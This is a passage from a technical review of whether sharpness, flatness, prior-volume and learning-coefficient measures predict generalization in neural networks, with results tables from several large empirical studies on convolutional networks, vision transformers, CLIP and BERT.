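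Results on grokking are mixed. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), changes in the coefficient during training tracked the onset of generalization, even though the estimates used only training data. But its final value increased with the network's width, although networks of every width generalized. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes a sine-wave regression problem on which the coefficient ranked two models in the wrong order. A wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower coefficient than a linear model that generalized.

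The coefficient measures how much volume a solution has within a particular model, so comparing it across architectures is risky. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1,

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The simple function has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ and the lookup table has one of $\tfrac1{16}$. The example is contrived, but it means that a low coefficient indicates a simple function only if the architecture gives simple functions more volume.

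### The prior probability of a function

Instead of looking near the trained weights, one can add up the prior probability of all weights that compute the same function $f$:

$$P(f)=\Pr_{w\sim\text{prior}}\big[\text{the network with weights }w\text{ computes }f\big].$$

For a classifier, $f$ can be the list of classes it predicts for a fixed set of images. $P(f)$ is the same for all symmetric copies of a network because it includes every copy. It also stays the same when we change coordinates, if we transform the prior to match.

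It also has a direct link with test error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function that classifies all $m$ training examples correctly has an error of at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

This is the counting argument for short descriptions, with $P(f)$ in place of $2^{-B}$. For 500 examples, $P(f)=10^{-20}$ and $\delta=0.05$, it guarantees an error below 9.8%.

Zhang and colleagues compared a function's prior probability, $P(f)$, with sharpness. They first used a small network with seven binary inputs and estimated $P(f)$ from 100 million random weight settings. Among the 1,000 functions that stochastic gradient descent found most often, those with higher $P(f)$ generally had flatter minima. This suggests that flatness is an imperfect local indicator of a function's total volume.

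For images, $P(f)$ is far too small to estimate by drawing random weights. The outputs of a very wide network with random weights follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs for any set of images have a joint Gaussian distribution. They used this to approximate the probability of any list of predicted classes. They trained a fully connected network on 500 images to distinguish digits 0–4 from 5–9, then trained a fully connected network and ResNet-50 on 5,000 images to distinguish cars from cats.

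To get networks with different test accuracy, they added mislabeled images to the training set, from none up to as many as there were correctly labeled images. All the networks classified the correctly labeled images perfectly, but those trained with more mislabeled images had worse test accuracy. With plain stochastic gradient descent, $\log P(f)$ correlated closely with test accuracy, and sharpness correlated with it much less closely.

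When they switched the optimizer to Adam, the correlation between sharpness and generalization broke down in the fully connected networks. It also broke down on the digits with Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat minima. The correlation for $\log P(f)$ barely changed. In ResNet-50, switching to Adam affected the sharpness correlation less. When training continued after the training error reached zero, sharpness kept falling but $P(f)$ stayed constant.

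These results are good evidence that sharpness can change without the function changing, but the comparison gives $P(f)$ an advantage. $P(f)$ is calculated from predictions that include those on the test images, though not the correct labels, whereas sharpness uses only the training set. Mislabeled training images make the predictions on test images more erratic, and erratic predictions have a low prior probability. The calculation also depends on the optimizer only through the predictions, so some of its robustness is built in. The experiments don't establish that $P(f)$ can distinguish two well-trained networks whose accuracies differ by a point or two.

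Summing $P(f)$ over all functions that fit the training set $S$ gives the marginal likelihood $P(S)$, the probability that a random network classifies every training example correctly. It appears in a PAC-Bayes bound that shrinks as $P(S)$ grows. In a wider audit of generalization measures, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that this bound correctly reflected differences in the dataset, the share of wrong labels and the amount of training data. But $P(S)$ has one value for each architecture and training set, so it cannot rank networks trained with different optimizers. The Gaussian-process calculation also leaves out feature learning.

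### Measuring the volume around a trained network

To estimate the volume directly, one starts at the trained weights, moves in a random direction until the network has changed by more than a set tolerance, and records the distance $r$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume is the average of $r^d$ over all directions, multiplied by the volume of the unit ball. This volume includes only weights that one can reach in a straight line from the trained weights without exceeding the tolerance.

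The average is correct in principle but almost impossible to compute from a few hundred directions, because nearly all of it comes from extremely rare directions. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction has components along all the axes, so the narrow ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius of 3.16, so a typical estimate of the volume is too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

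*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reduces this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. It also replaces ordinary volume with probability under the initialization distribution, and defines the tolerance as a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network's predictions. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the paper estimates that a random initialization would fall within the tolerance with probability one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

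This is nearly 12 decimal digits per weight, while a standard 32-bit number stores only about seven. So the estimate is probably far too low, unless training moved many weights well outside the range of their starting distribution.

The comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for bad predictions on a separate set of images. Both had low training loss, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the validation images also diverged strongly from the loss on the separate set.

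However, the volume of Pythia 31M shrank throughout training, as expected of a network that is learning more. So across stages of training, a larger volume does not mean better predictions.

The volumes of both architectures also grew roughly as the tolerance to the power $d/2$, as they would if every direction had ordinary curvature. This exponent conflicts with the much smaller estimates of the local learning coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their tolerance or their prior explains the difference. The method itself may also produce this exponent, because nearly every random direction has a component along a curved one. The distance then grows as the square root of the tolerance even if many other directions are perfectly flat.

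The amount of training data can reverse the relationship between volume and generalization. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and measured their volumes on the same small training set. A fully connected network trained on 60 digits reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on 60,000 reached 97.7%. Measured on the 60 digits, the networks trained on more data had much smaller volumes, although they generalized far better.

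The bound for $P(f)$ allows this because it divides $\ln(1/P(f))$ by the number of training examples. A network chosen with a thousand times as much data can have a far smaller volume and still have a better guarantee. When Fan and colleagues kept the training set the same, smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimization both led to larger volumes and higher accuracy, which is the usual pattern. In modular arithmetic, however, the volume shrank steadily during grokking as test accuracy rose. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was flatter by the relative flatness measure once the network generalized.

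### Do most solutions generalize?

According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well, so training finds good solutions mainly because they take up more of the weight space. One can test this by drawing random weights until a network fits the data, but the search soon becomes too slow as the training set grows.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studies networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. These weights can't be rescaled by arbitrary factors, and volume is the number of weight settings. The paper uses a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk avoids each combination shows how many networks have it. For the paper's smallest network, with about 76,000 weights, the table gives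 the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training set and the average test accuracy after gradient descent.

| Data | Training images | Most common accuracy | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

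Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks with more data. This holds for the difference in percentage points, but relative error shows no consistent trend. On MNIST, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Volume accounts for much of the generalization in these experiments, but gradient descent still found better solutions than the typical one in every case.

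*High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), by contrast, reports that high-volume solutions generally outperformed those found by stochastic gradient descent, especially in narrower networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simple model of deep networks, solutions found by random guessing generalize worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

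## How well do sharpness measures rank convolutional networks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers testing their own new measure on networks they trained for the purpose. Larger studies compare many measures on the same networks, or track one measure across many changes in training. These studies mostly use small images and convolutional networks, because ranking measures reliably can take thousands of training runs.

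### Over 10,000 networks and 40 measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They used three values for each setting and trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They repeated this five times and trained another set on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

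Each run stopped at a training loss of about 0.01. If each run had lasted a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. Each batch normalization layer was also folded into the convolution before it. This leaves the network's function unchanged but removes the symmetry that allows the weights into a normalized unit to be scaled up or down without changing its output.

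A Kendall correlation over all the networks can be misleading. Depth strongly affected the gap, so a measure based only on depth, with ties broken at random, would reach $\tau=0.362$. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting. For each of the seven settings, they computed $\tau$ within every group of three such networks and averaged the results. Their main score, $\Psi$, is the mean of these averages. The depth-only measure has a $\Psi$ of 0.11.

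Their sharpness measures reverse the procedure of adaptive sharpness. Instead of fixing the size of the change and recording the damage, they fix the damage and record the size. In the version relative to weight size, $\alpha'$ is the largest number for which

$$\max_{|u_i|\le\alpha'|w_i|+0.001}E(w+u)\le 0.1,$$

where $E$ is the training error, and the measure is $1/\alpha'^2$. Without the constant 0.001, rescaling ReLU units would not affect it. Scaling up the output layer would not affect it either, because that changes the loss but not the number of errors.

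The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. "Yes" in the second column means that rescaling single ReLU units does not change the measure. The last column gives the score on a second test, explained below.

| Measure | Invariant to rescaling? | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | Nearly | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Worst-case sharpness times squared weight norm | No | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
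| Squared weight norm after balancing the layers | Whole layers only | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.012 |
| Average sharpness times squared weight norm | No | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.023 |
| Average sharpness, relative to weight size | Nearly | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.024 |
| Path norm | Yes | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Variance of the gradient after training | No | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | Yes | 0.078 | 0.154 | 0.001 |
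| Squared weight norm | No | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Number of weights | Yes | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Distance from the initial weights | No | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Spectral bound | Whole layers only | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |

The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. The spectral bound multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, along with some other terms.

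Relative worst-case sharpness did best. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalization gaps plus random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this ranking had a $\Psi$ of 0.487, slightly worse than the sharpness measure. But over all pairs of networks, it did much better than the sharpness measure, with $\tau=0.714$. The sharpness measure's $\tau$ was only slightly higher than the 0.438 for gaps with 5 points of noise.

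Invariance alone does not explain how well a measure ranks the networks. The path norm and the Fisher–Rao norm are both invariant to rescaling, but the Fisher–Rao norm did much worse. Part of the reason is that it includes a factor that grows with depth, while deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps in this experiment. The spectral bound does not change when whole layers are rescaled, but it ranked the networks backwards.

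The scores for individual settings show where it helps to measure changes relative to weight size. The last column gives the correlation for a rule of thumb about each setting, such as "more dropout means a smaller gap."

| Setting varied | Worst-case sharpness times squared weight norm | Relative worst-case sharpness | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout rate | −0.359 | 0.148 | 0.969 |
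| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.185 | 0.269 | 0.171 |

For networks that differed in learning rate or weight decay, relative sharpness did about as well as ranking them by the setting itself, and for dropout it did far worse. It improved most on the rule of thumb for the choice of optimizer, where that rule failed. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, ordinary sharpness ranked networks with different weight decay in the wrong order, but here even the version that ignores weight size did fairly well. Folding in the normalization layers probably explains much of this difference, because it removes the free scale that weight decay would otherwise change.

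The second test tries to rule out a common cause, such as a learning rate that affects both sharpness and the gap. For two randomly chosen networks, let $V_\mu$ record which one has the higher measure and $V_g$ which one has the larger gap. For a set $S$ of settings whose values $U_S$ are known for both networks, Jiang and colleagues computed

$$\frac{I(V_\mu;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)},$$

the share of the uncertainty about $V_g$ that knowing $V_\mu$ removes. They then took the lowest value over all sets of up to two settings. Relative worst-case sharpness scored 0.054, so it always removed at least 5% of the uncertainty. Gaps with 5 points of noise scored 0.050.

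This test does not distinguish positive from negative relationships, so a measure that ranks networks backwards can score well. A version of the spectral bound that uses distances from the initial weights scored 0.056, slightly more than relative sharpness. The test also accounts for only two settings, leaving five others that could affect both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues could not include all seven because the networks being compared would then have identical settings.

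Relative sharpness also had the highest $\Psi$ on house numbers, at 0.517, but its lead depended on when training stopped. On CIFAR-10 networks trained only to a loss of 0.1, its $\Psi$ was 0.256, below the path norm's 0.345.

The same sharpness also no longer ranked networks well when it was put into a full PAC-Bayes bound, which had a $\Psi$ of −0.059. The bound's correlations for depth and width were identical to those of the number of weights. The bound contains a sum over all the weights, which seems to have outweighed the sharpness.

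### What an average can hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a measure meant to explain generalization should work under every change in the range being studied. It objects to averaging because a good average can hide changes under which the measure always fails.

They trained convolutional networks similar to those of Jiang and colleagues, using five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). They ran each of the 1,000 combinations with ten random seeds, for 10,000 runs in total. They use the term "environment" for two combinations that differ in only one setting, such as depth 2 versus depth 3. Each combination has ten networks, so each environment contains 100 pairs of networks to compare.

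For a measure $C$ and gap $G$, with primes marking the second network in a pair, the sign-error is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\operatorname{sgn}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C'-C)\big].$$

Apart from ties, the sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. It is 0 for a perfect measure, 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a measure that is always wrong. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error over all environments.

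Dziugaite and colleagues ignored pairs whose gaps were too close to distinguish with 10,000 test images. Their rule works out to a minimum difference of about 2 percentage points, and they gave more weight to larger differences. Changing the width hardly changed the gap, so the filter removed most comparisons of width, leaving 328 of 4,000 environments.

All 24 measures tested had a robust sign-error of 1.0, so each had at least one environment in which it was always wrong. Six of the 24 come from PAC-Bayes theory and use average sharpness. Among these, average sharpness relative to weight size did fairly well in many environments. It usually predicted the right direction when depth changed from 3 to 4 blocks of layers, but it was less consistent from 3 to 6 and failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures across depths were on CIFAR-10.

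Failures were much rarer on house numbers alone, although the PAC-Bayes measure that combines average sharpness with the weight norm still had a robust sign-error of 1.0. Its sign-error exceeded 0.01 in only ten depth environments, all with wide networks trained at low learning rates on just 6,250 images. It also did so in sixteen width environments, all with the shallowest networks and high learning rates.

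The maximum is a harsh criterion because one bad environment gives a measure the worst possible score, and there were 1.6 million comparisons, or 16,000 environments before filtering. It therefore cannot distinguish a measure that fails once from one that fails constantly. When Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all environments with the same change, such as depth 2 to depth 3, the highest sign-error of relative average sharpness was well below 1. In a separate test, they fitted a straight line to predict the size of the generalization gap from each measure, and the PAC-Bayes sharpness measures and the path norm were among the best predictors.

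The 24 measures also left out worst-case sharpness, so the measure that did best in the earlier comparison was not tested here. Judging by their formulas, only four of the 24 stay the same when single ReLU units are rescaled: two path norms, the number of weights and a measure of the output margin. Ten more stay the same only when whole layers are rescaled, and nine change under both kinds of rescaling. The remaining one, relative average sharpness, would be invariant if its definition did not include a small constant.

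### When the largest Hessian eigenvalue stops tracking accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, studied the largest Hessian eigenvalue in more detail. It is not invariant, but they wanted to know whether it is still a useful guide to generalization among networks that ordinary training reaches. They mainly used VGG-11 without batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy, and changed one part of the training at a time.

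| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and proportionally larger batches | Falls | About the same |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimization, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimization, large batches | Falls | No gain, sometimes a small loss |
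| Very high dropout rate | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalization, large batches | No consistent fall | Rises at high learning rates |

The link held for small batches and weakened gradually as the batches got larger. The eigenvalue kept falling because of the stability limit of gradient descent. With large batches, training settles where the largest eigenvalue is close to 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 400 for a rate of 0.005 and 40 for a rate of 0.05, so the learning rate mostly determines the eigenvalue.

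Very low sharpness did not guarantee good accuracy either. Some networks trained with small and large batches had similar eigenvalues, but the small-batch networks were much more accurate.

Stochastic gradient descent found all the minima in these experiments, which answers the objection that only artificial rescaling breaks the link between sharpness and generalization. The experiments do not show whether an invariant measure would fail too. The eigenvalue may have fallen partly because training ended at flatter rescaled copies of similar functions, which would leave accuracy unchanged.

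*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had already reported mixed evidence for the flat minima hypothesis. In DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, larger batches raised the largest eigenvalue, as the hypothesis predicts, but networks trained with regularization tended to have larger eigenvalues and generalized better.

The eigenvalue can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. For a residual network in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025), the eigenvalue was lowest at epoch 1,000, where accuracy was 55.4%. Choosing by another criterion computed from the Hessian gave epoch 300, where accuracy was 56.9%.

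### The fragility audit

Small changes in training often leave test error almost unchanged. Zhang and Louis argue that a good measure should then stay almost unchanged too, and they call a measure fragile if it doesn't.

Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50 trained on 100 to 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases.

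The path norm is invariant to the rescaling of ReLU units, so that invariance did not prevent the problem. Normalization layers add another symmetry, and Zhang and Louis prove that training can move along it. Suppose that multiplying all of a network's weights by a positive number never changes its function. Then a run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has a twin run with an exponentially growing learning rate and an adjusted weight decay. After $t$ steps, the twin's weights are

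$$\tilde w_t=\alpha^{-t}w_t,$$

for a suitable $\alpha$ slightly below 1. Both runs compute the same function at every step, but with $\alpha=0.9999$ the twin's weights are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. This is an unusual way to train, but it reaches the larger weights without anyone rescaling them afterwards.

Zhang and Louis expect both the path norm and standard PAC-Bayes measures to grow enormously in the twin run. For the path norm, folding in the normalization layers first, as Jiang and colleagues did, would remove this effect. One common PAC-Bayes measure should not grow at all, judging by its formula:

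$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac m\delta+10},$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest noise level that keeps the average training error at or below 10%. If all the weights become 22,000 times as large, the network tolerates 22,000 times as much noise, and the ratio $\|w\|^2/\sigma^2$ stays the same. It would change only if the search for $\sigma$ had an upper limit.

This PAC-Bayes measure ranked networks trained on one dataset moderately well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, with a $\Psi$ of 0.360, but it can fail to tell an easy dataset from a hard one. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. It gave nearly the same values for all three datasets, although the test errors were clearly different and fell at different rates as the training sets grew. It was also typically insensitive to wrong labels.

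Once the networks classified every training image correctly, several PAC-Bayes measures kept rising slowly under Adam but stayed flat under stochastic gradient descent. Measures of the output margin were more stable after this point, but when Zhang and Louis varied the amount of data, the curves for these measures still changed shape with the learning rate.

To compare fragility across measures, they scored how much each one varied between networks with nearly the same test error, then subtracted the variation due to random seeds. The PAC-Bayes measures, path norms and spectral distances were highly unstable by this score, while the number of weights scored about zero. But a measure can be stable because it hardly responds to anything, and Jiang and colleagues found that the number of weights ranked networks in the wrong order.

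Zhang and Louis also acknowledge the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, because different optimizers can find different functions. They reply that they criticize only large changes in a measure when predictions or test error stay about the same. Networks with equal test error can still compute different functions, so the comparison is cleanest in the twin runs, where the functions are identical.

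They also say they tested the best available versions of these measures, including normalized ones. Their list includes average sharpness relative to weight size, but not normalized sharpness or information-geometric sharpness.

### The case for function-based bounds

Zhang and Louis recommend more work on measures that depend on the network's function instead of its weights, such as the marginal-likelihood bound, which did distinguish the three datasets. For technical reasons, they computed this bound on two-class versions of the datasets, so its results are not fully comparable with those of the PAC-Bayes measure.

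The bound is stable partly because it doesn't depend on training settings. On Jiang and colleagues' networks, it could vary only with depth and width, provided we also left dropout out of the random networks. Even with perfect scores on both settings, its $\Psi$ would be at most $2/7$, or about 0.29. Relative worst-case sharpness reached 0.516 because it also varies with how a network was trained.

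The bound applies to a random function consistent with the training data, and that function may generalize differently from the trained network. Zhang and Louis accept this and describe the bound as a tool for calibrating other measures. They also cite theoretical limits on how tight any bound can be when a network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data.

### What the comparisons leave untested

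Relative worst-case sharpness has the best record in these studies, but only Jiang and colleagues tested it. They fixed the error caused by the perturbation at 10%, so they did not have to choose a perturbation radius. For adaptive sharpness, that choice can change even the sign of the correlation with generalization. Their criterion probably allows fairly large changes to the weights, and large changes also worked better in some of Cheng and colleagues' networks.

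None of the four main studies tested relative flatness, normalized sharpness or the local learning coefficient. The only measures they tested that stay the same under every smooth change of coordinates were computed from the outputs or the architecture alone. Their results provide much evidence about ordinary sharpness and sharpness scaled by weight size, but little about the more fully invariant measures.

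Jiang and colleagues, and Dziugaite and colleagues, also trained without the usual data augmentation, because many networks could not reach a low enough training loss with it. Taleghani and colleagues found that augmentation made networks sharper by their measure while shrinking the generalization gap, so a comparison that included augmentation could give quite different rankings.

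## Do invariant measures predict test error in transformers and fine-tuned models?

The comparisons in the previous section used small convolutional networks trained from scratch, mostly without data augmentation. Transformers usually need a lot of augmentation, and many models in practical use are fine-tuned, meaning that a pretrained model is trained further on a particular task. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation by the size of the weights, under these conditions. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well.

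### Comparing models on one loss surface

The usual intuition for flat minima is that new data shifts the loss surface slightly, and a network in a wide basin still has a low loss after the shift. Because this intuition concerns different points on a single surface, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture. This excludes comparisons across depths and widths, which were a large part of Jiang and colleagues' test. They also measured sharpness on the same unaltered training examples, even when the models were trained differently, for example with different augmentation. These restrictions should make it easier for sharpness to predict test error, because the models don't differ in architecture.

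Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness with $p=\infty$. They also computed the average version, and they computed both versions with and without logit normalization. All are invariant to rescaling (approximately for GELU activations), but not to the matrix symmetries of attention layers.

They studied six sets of models:

- 56 vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches with attention layers. Other researchers had trained them on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay, dropout and learning rates. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
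- 54 similar transformers, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. One was the original model and the other 71 were fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
- 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random seed.
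- 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers, which they trained on CIFAR-10 themselves. They analyzed only those with at most 1% training error.

The table gives the range of Kendall correlations between sharpness and ordinary test error over the three or four perturbation radii tested. A negative value means that sharper models tended to have lower error.

| Models | Worst case, normalized logits | Worst case, raw logits | Average, normalized logits | Average, raw logits |
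|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, ImageNet only | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| Transformers, ImageNet-21k first | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.46 to 0.18 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
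| Transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.11 | −0.46 to −0.41 |

Most of the correlations are close to zero or negative. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of their settings supports either hypothesis, which slightly overstates the result. In the first row, average sharpness with normalized logits had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.46, and they acknowledge in their appendix that low sharpness did indicate low test error there. This measure has an advantage on ImageNet because training there usually stops well short of zero training error, and the remaining gradient affects it less. But the same measure had a negative correlation for the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so nobody could have known whether to rely on it without already knowing the models' test errors.

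In the first set of models, worst-case sharpness with normalized logits mainly separated the transformers trained with dropout from those trained without it. The two groups did not differ in test error in the same way. In the first two sets combined, the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more accurate but had much higher worst-case sharpness.

The BERT result on MNLI is weaker evidence because all 50 models had nearly the same accuracy, which left little variation for sharpness to predict. In the main comparison, at a radius of 0.0005, the correlation with worst-case sharpness was only 0.04.

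### Augmentation groups and the learning rate

The CIFAR-10 experiments tested three possible reasons for the poor results: transformers, larger datasets, and training that stopped too far from a minimum. The experiments varied the learning rate, the strength of sharpness-aware minimization, the data augmentation, and whether training used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks clearly tended to have higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation at a radius of 0.001 was only 0.30 with normalized logits and −0.36 without. Pooling groups can reverse a correlation. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 8%, 9% and 10%, while three trained with it have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. The correlation is 1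 within each group. But the sharper network has the higher error in only the six pairs within groups, and the lower error in the nine pairs across groups, so the overall correlation is $(6-9)/15=-0.2$.

When the groups were pooled, ordinary worst-case sharpness with $p=\infty$ had a correlation of 0.29 or 0.30 at every radius. The adaptive versions, which are invariant, did no better, although on average they did better within the groups.

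The ResNets show that the overall correlation can be weak even without transformers, large datasets or unfinished training. For the vision transformers, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried twelve definitions of sharpness at four radii each, and all 48 correlations with test error were negative. Correlations within the groups weren't consistently positive either, except among transformers trained with augmentation, where several definitions correlated positively with test error. The researchers suggest that fitting the training data more closely still helps when augmentation is heavy, whereas the other runs had already converged.

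In both architectures, networks trained with higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially within a group. This may explain some of the stronger correlations in earlier studies. The learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalized networks, weight decay all affect the noise in stochastic gradient descent, so a study that varies these settings may mostly be varying the noise. If more noise improves generalization, sharpness will seem to predict test error, but the relationship can disappear or reverse when a high learning rate does not help.

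### When the test data comes from a different source

Fine-tuning is one case where a high learning rate can do harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the CLIP models on several other collections of images with ImageNet's classes. These are the correlations between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error at a radius of 0.002:

| Test images | Normalized logits | Raw logits |
|---|---|---|
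| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way) | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | −0.47 | −0.51 |

Flatter models did worse on all four datasets that differ substantially from ImageNet. The proposed explanation is that CLIP learned features from a far larger and more varied dataset, and these features still work on drawings and unusual photographs. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate changes these features less but also leads to a sharper minimum. Sharp models would then do better because they preserve more of what CLIP learned, not because sharpness itself is useful.

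This explanation is plausible because models with higher learning rates did have higher error on the unfamiliar images, but the study did not check whether the correlation disappears among models with the same learning rate. The pattern also has exceptions. At the largest radius, average sharpness with normalized logits had positive correlations of 0.26 on ImageNet-R and 0.23 on ImageNet-A.

For BERT, the unfamiliar data was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple rules such as counting shared words give the wrong answer. Accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from about 5% to 55%, so the measures had plenty of variation to predict. The worst-case measures still had only weak negative correlations there, while one average measure reached −0.58. In another part, the average measures had positive correlations of up to 0.24.

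Fine-tuning does not always produce this result. Among the ResNet-18 networks that Taleghani and colleagues fine-tuned, flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps, but the test images came from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

### Relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm

The weak results could be specific to adaptive sharpness. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested two other rescaling-invariant measures, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers with various kinds of regularization, using ten random seeds for each. Networks with the same seed had the same starting weights and the same order of training data.

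The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalization gap.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (high = sharp) | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 100% | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 100% | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
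| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

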